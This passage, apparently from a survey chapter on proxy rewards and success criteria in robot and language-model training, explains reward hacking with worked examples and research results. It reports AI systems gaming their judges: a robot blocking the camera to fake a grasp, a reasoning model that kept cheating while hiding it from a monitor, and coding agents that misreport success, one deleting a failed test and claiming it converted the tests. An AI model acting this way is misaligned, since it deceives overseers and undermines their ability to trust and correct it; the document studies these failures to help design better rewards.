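This might be harmless if the lowest value is not very bad. Their second theorem identifies when it is costly. The condition is that for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute, a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that full optimization will bring utility down to u or below. (If the proxy keeps fluctuating instead of settling, utility may recover at times, but it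 keeps falling back to about that level.)

Suppose x measures a robot's speed and y its care, both in invented units, with U = x + y and the constraint

$$e^x + e^y \leq 2$$

The robot starts at x = −1 and y = 0, where utility is −1, and its proxy measures only speed. If care can't fall below −1, speed rises to 0.49 and utility rises to −0.51, so the incomplete objective helps. If care can fall to −5, speed rises to 0.69 but utility drops to −4.31. Speed can't exceed 0.693 however much care the robot gives up, so the loss of care soon outweighs the gain in speed.

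If the constraint is x + y ≤ 0 instead, giving up one unit of care allows one more unit of speed. Optimizing speed then raises utility from −1 to 0, no matter how low care falls. The condition fails here because x and y can go to infinity in opposite directions without reducing utility.

Several of these assumptions don't fit the can task. In the model, lowering any omitted attribute always makes room to raise another, but knocking over a glass rarely helps a robot place a can. A pass-or-fail reward is not strictly increasing either, so a robot that almost always succeeds has little to gain from being rougher. The damage an arm can do in 200 steps is limited, and real training stops well short of complete optimization. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for requirements that compete with success, such as gentleness when there is a deadline, but it doesn't show that every omission leads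 to disaster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an example of a system that recommends online content, where utility rises and then falls as the system optimizes its proxy. Stopping early would keep the gain, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work among discussions of limiting how strongly a system optimizes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose that a person change the proxy at regular intervals, depending on which attributes have suffered.

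### When a proxy can be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a *hackable* proxy in terms of the policies a robot could choose rather than the features of the world. A proxy is hackable if the robot could raise the expected proxy return and lower the expected true return by switching from one available policy to another.

Another example, again with invented numbers, compares two new policies. Policy A succeeds in 95 per cent of episodes and damages something in 40 per cent. Policy B succeeds in 90 per cent and damages something in 5 per cent. The proxy is the success rate, and the true reward subtracts D from it for each damaging episode, averaged over all episodes. If D is 0.5, A's true reward is 0.75 and B's is 0.875, so moving from B to A raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If D is 0.1, A's true reward is 0.91 and B's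 is 0.895. Both measures then rank A higher, so the proxy isn't hackable as long as the robot can choose only A or B.

This safety disappears when more policies are available. A slightly gentler version of A, with 94.9 per cent success and 30 per cent damage, is worth 0.919 at D = 0.1. It is better than A by the true reward but worse by the proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the robot can choose any policy that depends only on the current state, including ones that act partly at random, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result assumes that neither reward gives all policies the same return.

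A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the proxy and the true reward weight these frequencies differently enough to rank some policies differently, some small change to a policy will raise one return and lower the other. But when the robot has only a finite set of policies, some proxies can't be hacked even though they treat as equal some policies that the true reward ranks differently.

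Nearly every success test is hackable in this sense, because it doesn't rank policies exactly as people would. A test counts as hackable if any switch between policies would raise the score but give a result people consider worse, even if the loss is tiny and training never makes that switch. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all policies, but designers can't use it to predict which success tests will cause trouble.

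### Putting a price on damage

The most direct repair is to subtract a penalty D for each episode with damage. The expected rewards are then 0.95 − 0.40D for policy A and 0.90 − 0.05D for policy B, so B is better when

$$D > \frac{0.95-0.90}{0.40-0.05} = \frac{0.05}{0.35} \approx 0.14$$

At exactly this penalty, the designer is treating seven damaging episodes as equal in value to one success.

| Penalty per damaging episode | A | B | Best choice |
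|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.895 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | B |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 | B |
| 20 | −7.05 | −0.10 | Do nothing, for 0 |

Choosing this number is difficult because people rarely know how many scratches they would accept for one more success. Navasardyan and colleagues used human feedback to calibrate a quality score that gives 5 points for a completed task and subtracts 0.5 for minor harm and 2 for severe harm. These penalties are 0.1 and 0.4 of the reward for completing the task. If the damage occurs in successful episodes and failures earn nothing, the score would favour A when the damage is minor and B when it is severe.

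Like Prism-GRPO's quality score, a damage penalty can make staying still the best choice early in training. With D = 0.2, a policy that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and does damage in 50 per cent averages −0.05 per attempt, whereas staying still earns 0. The designer could start from demonstrations or add the penalty only once the robot succeeds fairly often. But if the penalty is added late, the robot may already have learned a rough method and may rarely try a gentler one.

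Finally, the penalty needs a measure of damage, and that measure can be wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which trained agents on nine faulty rewards, distinguishes errors of weight, concept and scope. An error of weight would be to penalize a broken pot too lightly. An error of concept would be to measure damage by contact force, since a light touch can tip over a glass and a heavy pan can survive a hard knock. An error of scope would be to count collisions of the arm but not of the can it is holding. In each case, the robot has a reason to avoid what the designer measured, which may not be the damage itself.

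### Setting a limit instead

With a *constraint*, the algorithm maximizes success while keeping damage below a limit. The designer has to decide how much damage is acceptable, but no longer has to set its weight relative to success. If the limit is 10 per cent of episodes, only B is allowed. At 50 per cent, A is better. At 3 per cent, neither is allowed, and the robot has to find another policy or do nothing.

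If the limit on damage is 20 per cent of episodes, the best option is to pick A at random in three episodes out of seven and B otherwise. The robot then does damage in exactly 20 per cent of episodes and succeeds in about 92 per cent. The damage rate rises to the limit because the constraint doesn't reward staying further below it. A designer who intended 20 per cent as a worst case would get that rate in normal operation.

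Algorithms often enforce such a limit by adjusting a penalty during training, raising it when damage is above the limit and lowering it when damage is below. In the example, the mixture is optimal only if the penalty settles at about 0.14, where A and B are equally good. Such a constraint is therefore a way to find the penalty automatically. It doesn't protect anything while the robot is still learning, because the algorithm raises the penalty only after damage has occurred.

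A stricter version applies the limit to each episode, so that an attempt with damage can't count as a success. Because the damage may occur in successful or failed episodes, A would then pass between 55 and 60 per cent of the time and B between 85 and 90 per cent. B scores higher, and the designer doesn't have to choose D. But once the robot has exceeded the limit, it has no incentive to avoid further damage in that episode, such as breaking a second glass, unless the episode ends there and the designer also makes sure that ending early isn't an advantage.

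Shukla and colleagues used a limit of this kind. An attempt to pick up an object fails if the total force of the robot's collisions exceeds 5,000 newtons. The limit is 7,500 for placing objects and 10,000 for opening or closing doors and drawers. The earlier version of the benchmark had no limit for doors and drawers, and they report that the new limit is the main reason their policies fall short on those tasks. Lowering the limit for picking and placing to 1,400 newtons, a figure from industrial safety standards, reduced performance by 5 to 20 per cent, depending on the task. They applied this lower limit only in testing, so policies trained under it might have done better.

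Total force is a crude measure of harm because a long, gentle push can score the same as a hard blow. If the simulator adds up the force at each step, a steady push of 25 newtons for 200 steps totals 5,000, the same as a one-step impact of 5,000 newtons. A limit on peak force would distinguish the two but could still allow damage from prolonged pressure, so the designer may need to limit both the total and the peak.

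### General measures of side effects

Penalties and constraints cover only the damage that somebody anticipated. Some researchers have therefore tried to penalize large changes to the world in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an early proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), which compares the likely states of the world with those that would have occurred if the agent had never existed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own model supports the basic idea, because a robot that raises one attribute and leaves all the others unchanged can only increase utility.

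But moving the can is a change too, so a useful measure has to treat some changes as more serious than others. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), penalizes the loss of options. Let R(x; s) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the world is now in state x, and would have been in the baseline state x′ if the agent had done nothing, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N possible states:

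$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(x';s) - R(x;s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose there are only four states, in which the can is either at its starting point or beside the pot, and the pot is either whole or broken. For simplicity, let R be 1 if the robot can reach a state at all and 0 otherwise. Before the robot acts, it can reach all four states. If it moves the can without breaking the pot, all four remain reachable and the penalty is 0. If it breaks the pot, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole pot, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5, even though nobody listed the pot as something to protect.

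The choice of baseline affects what the agent learns. If the penalty compares the present with the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as eating food that is on the table. If it compares the present with what would have happened without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks, then puts the vase back on the belt because it would have broken without the agent. They propose comparing each action with doing nothing for one step from the current state.

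*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer chooses n extra reward functions. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could expect if it took action a now and then did its best to pursue goal i. Apart from scaling, the penalty for an action is the average change compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

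$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

If one of the extra goals is to put the pot on a shelf, breaking the pot might reduce that goal's value from 0.9 to 0, which adds 0.9λ/n to the penalty. Unlike relative reachability, this measure also penalizes gains in value, which discourages the agent from gaining more control over its surroundings than the task requires. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated extra goals could lead agents to avoid side effects.

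With both measures, the designer must still choose how much weight to give the penalty. They can also discourage the task itself. Opening a tin of food is irreversible, so a robot with a high penalty for lost options would leave it closed. Relative reachability in its basic form treats every state as equally important, although people care much more about an unbroken pot than about the exact position of a crumb. How well attainable utility preservation works depends on whether the extra goals happen to involve the things that matter.

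Side-effect penalties are harder still to apply to a robot arm. With a camera image as input, nobody can list all the states, so the robot would have to learn approximate values, and errors in those values would become errors in the penalty. Doing nothing must also be harmless, as it is for an arm that can hold its position. But a humanoid in mid-stride falls over if it stops moving, so comparing each step with inaction could make an ordinary step look like a large side effect.

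## Who judges success: people, classifiers and vision-language models

In a simulator, code can read how far a drawer is open. On a real cabinet, a sensor has to measure this, or a person or trained model has to judge it from camera images. If the person or model is wrong, the policy learns from the incorrect judgment.

People are the obvious judges of success, but training needs a great many judgments. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboReward* that reinforcement learning on real robots has mostly relied on people who label each episode or on hand-written rewards that take a lot of trial and error to tune. Researchers have therefore spent years trying to replace the person with a model. People are imperfect judges too, and a policy can learn to exploit what they miss.

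### A grasp that only looked real

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The program fits a reward function to these choices, trains the agent on it, and shows the person new pairs of clips for which its predictions are least certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, applies this method to Atari games and simulated walking. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

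In another task that OpenAI describes, the robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked much like a grasp in a flat image. This was easier than grasping, so the robot could earn approval more reliably. Training reinforces whatever movements people approve of, so the robot needed no concept of deception to learn this.

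OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth and see whether the robot had grasped the object. The success criterion itself stayed the same. A second camera at a different angle would probably have helped too, but either fix corrects only a mistake that someone has already noticed.

### Learning from examples of success

A person can supply pictures of what success looks like, such as 100 images of an open drawer, instead of judging every attempt. Usually, a *classifier* then learns to tell these images from images of other states, such as those the robot visits, and its output becomes the reward. The person doesn't have to know how the robot should do the task, and can even create the examples in ways the robot can't, such as by using two hands.

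Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov call this problem *example-based control* in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021). Their algorithm learns to predict whether an action will lead to success later, without a separate reward. It solved simulated tasks that the earlier methods they tested could not, including picking up a hammer and knocking in a nail.

They also point out that examples of success don't show how often a given state means success. If e = 1 means that the task is done, and the subscript U refers to the person who collected the examples, then

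$$p(e=1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\; p_U(e=1)$$

The examples show how common a state is among successes (the numerator), but not how often the person produced that state across all attempts (the denominator).

Suppose 100 photographs show a can successfully placed beside a pot. The can appears to the left of the pot in 80 of them and in front of it in the other 20, where the camera can't show the distance between the two. If the person produced the left-hand view 80 times in total and the front view 40 times, the left-hand view always meant success and the front view meant success half the time. The same photographs could also come from 160 left-hand views and 20 front views, in which case the left-hand view meant success half the time and the front view always did.

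Any method that learns from such examples therefore needs an extra assumption. A common one is that the person visits each state as often as the robot does. Eysenbach and colleagues explain how this can fail when a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor. The high shelf is common in the examples and rare in the robot's experience, so the robot would learn to prefer high shelves, even though they may be much harder for it to reach. They propose preparing for the worst case instead, by choosing a policy that does well however often the person visited each state. In their experiments, though, the simpler assumption worked even in some cases where it was false.

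### Asking a model about a video

A classifier trained to detect success with one drawer is of little use for other tasks. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model that takes a short video and a question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and answers yes or no. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a model already trained on large amounts of images and text, on episodes labelled by people. When the labellers disagreed, they used the majority label. The model performed better with unfamiliar instructions and camera views than detectors designed for a single setting.

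Their detector still needed a rule for when success had to appear in an episode. For robot tasks defined by a final state, an episode counted as successful if the first clip showed failure and the last showed success. For tasks defined by behaviour in a simulated house, one successful clip anywhere in the episode was enough.

More recent models are designed to score almost any manipulation task. To build RoboReward, Lee and colleagues trained models to score video of a whole episode from 1, for no progress, to 5, for perfect completion. Most public robot recordings show successes, so they had to create failures. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with a new instruction that the video doesn't fulfil. They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.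 The larger model's average error was 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models they compared.

They then used different judges to train a real robot arm, starting from a policy trained on demonstrations. The table shows success rates in per cent over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5 | 10 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |
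| RoboReward, larger model | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics | 10 | 45 |

In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. A learned progress score worked better than a learned yes-or-no verdict, although the simulator's true yes-or-no verdict worked well. One likely reason is that a wrong verdict changes the reward by its full range, while an error of one level on a five-level scale changes it by only a quarter of that.

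In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million robot and human videos to estimate progress and the probability of success at each frame. During training, the model also predicts which of two videos better fulfils the instruction, so it can learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. Some pairs show different tasks, and others include a video played backwards to imitate lost progress. Liang and colleagues note that the model can't measure contact forces or grip firmness, so it may miss a failure until the failure becomes visible.

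When they trained a real robot arm with each model as judge, its success rate rose from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer and to 55 per cent with RoboReward. They attribute the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. A few months later, another group found the same weakness in Robometer.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against visual reward models in a simulator. They measured the results from the simulator's state, which the reward models never received. In their main task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails the task but opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further, the attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure*.

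Luo and colleagues started with a policy trained on 167 demonstrations, then ran reinforcement learning for 5,040 episodes per training run. At the end of each episode, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success was the reward. The control runs differed only in the reward, which was the distance the middle drawer had actually opened, as a fraction of 54 millimetres, capped at 1. The researchers tested each policy in the same 512 episodes. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of them and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent.

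| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise in the control runs is too small to distinguish from no change. Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs and in three repeat runs that Luo and colleagues added. Wrong-object failures exclude successful attempts that also opened the upper drawer. The share of all attempts that opened it rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the true measurement.

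The effect was smaller for a second starting policy in a different cabinet layout. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a reward for true progress raised success by 13.3 points and did not increase wrong-object failures. Pairing each test episode before and after training showed that, over five runs, 302 attempts that had previously achieved little became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

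Luo and colleagues then tested policies from the first set of runs, without further training, on a real arm with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and each row for trained policies combines three training runs.

| Policy | Success (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
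| Trained on the true opening | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The two trained groups had similar success rates, and the difference could easily be chance. Their rates of wrong-object failure differed by 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25. The effect therefore carried over to the real world, although its size there is uncertain. A team tracking only success would have seen an improvement and might have missed that the robot now opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

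### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

But the failures were a mixture. In 352 of them the arm achieved little, and in 72 it opened the wrong drawer. Robometer separated successes from the first group with an AUROC of 0.914 and from the second with only 0.539. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures in each group:

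$$\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 + \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 = 0.850$$

Robometer's overall accuracy would still have been 0.759 if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. Overall accuracy therefore depends mainly on the easy cases, but training makes the hard cases more common.

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer could tell the drawers apart by rescoring stored attempts with different instructions. Scores fell almost to zero with "pick up the cup", so the model does respond to the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The scores reflected that a drawer was opening, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

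Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, and Liang and colleagues report that it picks the right video in 97.6 per cent of pairs that show different tasks. But many of these pairs probably differ in obvious ways. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

Their results are consistent with the correlation Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success, since training on Robometer did make the robot succeed more often. But a test that measures only success can't show which other behaviors became more common.

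### How training reweights outcomes

The rise in wrong-object failures follows from a simple model of training. Suppose the starting policy produces outcome i with probability $p_i^0$, and the judge gives it the score $r_i$. Training looks for new probabilities $p_i$ that raise the average score, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p_i^0}$$

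The second sum is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The *temperature* β sets how much a given change costs. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total, so $r_i - \beta \log(p_i/p_i^0)$ must be the same for every outcome. Solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_i = \frac{p_i^0\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^0\, e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

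Each outcome's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this formula to the starting policy for the drawer task, with illustrative scores and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before (%) | Score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | Share after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2 | 0.6 | 3.32 | 57.1 | 30.4 |
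| Wrong drawer | 14.1 | 0.6 | 3.32 | 46.8 | 24.9 |
| Other failure | 68.7 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 83.9 | 44.7 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while attempts that achieve little become rarer. Wrong-object failures can become more common even if they score lower than successes. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average for all attempts, which is about 0.26 in this example. Robometer's actual average scores for the starting policy were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

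If the wrong drawer scores even slightly higher than the right one, stronger optimization eventually makes the robot worse at its task. If the wrong drawer scores 0.7 and the other scores stay the same, success rises from 17.2 per cent to 29 per cent at β = 0.5 and 31 per cent at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 it falls to 14 per cent, and the robot opens the wrong drawer 86 per cent of the time.

Luo and colleagues saw this happen in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy was frozen and training could only choose among 24 fixed sources of random variation. In one run with Robometer as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A run with the true reward raised successes from 12 to 54, so the restricted policy could learn the task.

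The formula is only approximate for unrestricted training. It redistributes probability among things the starting policy already does, while real training also creates new behaviour. The algorithm also limited the size of each update instead of subtracting this exact penalty. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the increase in reward over all eight Robometer runs. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, and they actually rose by 10.0 and 10.2. For one of the other rewards, it predicted a 27.7-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 15.5 points, so the formula is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size.

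### Predicting the wrong cube

A second task let Luo and colleagues make predictions before training. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy chooses a cube mostly by its position instead of its colour, so when it stacks the decoy, it does so instead of stacking the target. The score for stacking the decoy should therefore be compared with the score for stacking the target, not with the overall average.

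Robometer scored a cube higher when it was taken from the second of the two positions, whether it was the target or the decoy. When the decoy was near-red, position affected the score more than which cube was taken. Luo and colleagues therefore expected training to favour the decoy only when it was near-red and in the second position. If training included both near-red and blue decoys, they expected the low scores for blue decoys to shift the policy's choice of position, shared across both colours, towards the target.

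| Position of the target | Decoy | Score for stacking target | Score for stacking decoy | Predicted effect on decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20 → 69 |
| Second | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18 → 0 |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No increase | 18 → 0 |

All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, training on the simulator's true result eliminated the decoy stacks, so the increase came from Robometer's scores. The second placement used the same reward model and the same cubes in swapped positions, and a designer who tested only that placement would have concluded that Robometer was safe to use.

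Designers can use the same comparison to check a reward model before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, about a tenth or less of a training run, and a person could label that many from video. The check was right in all nine sets of training runs, although Luo and colleagues made two of those predictions after training. Someone also has to think of the relevant failure in advance. A check for wrong drawers would not reveal a policy that had learned to hide the drawer from the camera.

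### Putting the other objects back

Gentler training would only slow the increase in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the images that the reward model scores. After each simulated attempt, their repair works as follows:

1. Restore the simulator's saved state at each of the eight frames.
2. Put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it was at the start, and leave the robot and the named object as they are.
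3. Render the frames again and give them to the same Robometer with the same instruction.

If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed, so the attempt gets a low score. For the starting policy, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes.

Training on this *re-rendered reward* raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points, with no clear change in wrong-object failures. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, policies trained this way in simulation succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the originals.

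In one control, rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the reset made the difference. In another, a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successes, so the rule took away the reward for those successes too.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a list of the objects the instruction names and a simulator that stores every object's position. It can't be applied directly to video from a real robot. Because it puts everything back, it would also hide a glass that the arm had knocked over. A designer who cares about such damage would have to measure it separately.

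Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier for the drawer task on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. Training the second policy on the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further benefit. For a single known task, a classifier trained on a few hundred accurate labels was therefore more useful than a general model's score.

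### When the judge also ends the episode

On a real robot, a success detector often determines when an attempt stops as well as what reward it earns. A false positive then rewards the policy for a failure and ends the attempt before the robot can correct it, for example by opening a drawer that is still closed. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward gave high scores for the wrong object, which caused early resets and reinforced the wrong behaviour. In a two-stage task where a detected success also moved the robot on to the next stage, the success rate stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward but rose to 70 per cent with Robometer.

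A detector that runs throughout an episode has many chances to be wrong. If it had a 2 per cent chance of a false positive at each of 20 independent checks, it would wrongly stop about a third of failed attempts. The real figure would be lower because errors on neighbouring frames usually occur together. Even so, a detector that is accurate on single images can still be unreliable over a whole episode.

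Per-step rewards can make a false ending more attractive. In the method that Liang and colleagues used on the real arm, each step earns −1 plus the predicted progress, a sum that is never more than 0. The episode ends when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. As with a minimum-time reward, the robot accumulates less penalty if the episode ends early, and it can end the episode by triggering the detector, whether or not it has done the task.

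Luo and colleagues applied this rule to 4,464 stored attempts at the drawer task. The detector accepted 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes. It also accepted the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average compared with step 295 for successes, possibly because the upper drawer started partly open. Policies trained on the resulting returns opened the wrong drawer 11.1 percentage points more often and succeeded only 5.7 points more often. During training, the simulator calculated the reward as if the episode had stopped but let the arm continue to step 300. The reward alone therefore caused the increase in wrong-object failures. On a real robot, an early reset would also reduce the arm's practice.

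## Tests and graders as success criteria for language models

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can also be a policy. It observes the text so far, and each action adds a short piece of text. An episode is one complete answer, or a series of computer commands and the computer's replies. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to imitate human writing, then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on a US school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent this way. The reward depended only on the final answer and the layout of the text. Li and colleagues later used the same algorithm for the can task.

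| Task | Episode | Success test | Example of a false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A worked solution | The final answer matches a stored one | A faulty argument that ends in the right number |
| Programming | A series of changes to a program | The program passes a set of tests | A repair that breaks something the tests don't cover |
| Computer use | A series of clicks and keystrokes | A script accepts the final state of the computer | The right file, after the agent has deleted and rebuilt it |

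An agent working on a computer can sometimes change the code that tests its work, because the test may run on the same machine. This gives it a route into the target set that a robot arm doesn't have, since the arm can't change the simulator code that measures the can.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

*Outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer, while *process supervision* evaluates each step of the reasoning. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model reasons soundly in 40 per cent of its attempts at four-option multiple-choice questions and gets 90 per cent of those right. In the other attempts it reasons badly and in effect guesses, so it gets 25 per cent right. About 29 per cent of its correct answers then come from bad reasoning, and outcome supervision rewards them as much as the rest.

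Training would still favour sound reasoning here, because it passes more often. But if the longest option were correct 90 per cent of the time, picking it would pass as often as reasoning, so the reward would not favour either.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school word problems. Outcome supervision produced about as many correct final answers and needed less labelling. Sound reasoning also required either labels for individual steps or a learned judge that imitated such labels. Among solutions with correct final answers, the paper's methods cut the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

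*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared outcome and process supervision by using each to train a judge that chose among many solutions to the same problem. The process judge was trained on about 800,000 steps that people had labelled correct, incorrect or neutral. It estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.90, but if one of those steps is at 0.2 instead, the score is 0.18. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process judge picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the outcome judge and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. The two judges were trained on different data, but a smaller experiment that controlled for this also favoured process supervision.

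Lightman and colleagues did not use their judge as a reward, and a judge that works well for choosing solutions may fail when a policy trains against it. DeepSeek's researchers decided against process rewards for R1, partly because they expected the model to game a learned judge and partly because a single step is hard to define. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger. OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. Because the penalty applied to the text, after heavy training the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it.

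In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem. It accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones, so the outcome test covers the reasoning too. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

### Passing tests and working software

Programmers check software with *unit tests*, short programs that run one part of it and compare the result with the expected one. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real bug reports from open-source projects. It counts a repair as successful if it passes the tests that accompanied the human repair and doesn't break tests that passed before. The accompanying tests were written to check one person's repair, much as developers check a robot's success test with one scripted demonstration.

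METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured what such tests miss in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 repairs written by AI and decided which they would accept. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them, so METR expressed every result as a share of that figure. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

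The reviewers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the bug at all. Of these, only code quality is arguably a matter of taste. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because they got one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a repair after a review. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

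An earlier METR study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), found a wider gap on a smaller sample. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 per cent of attempts at 18 programming tasks, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use. Common faults were missing tests, missing documentation and untidy code. A reward for passing tests does not penalise these faults, so it does not train a model to avoid them.

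Both studies show that a rising pass rate can overstate progress, but neither trained a model, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from training on tests. An agent's own report can also overstate progress. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. In one case, an agent removed a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

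Keeping the tests where the agent can't read or change them prevents the most direct forms of gaming, but the agent can still pass without meeting requirements that the tests leave out.

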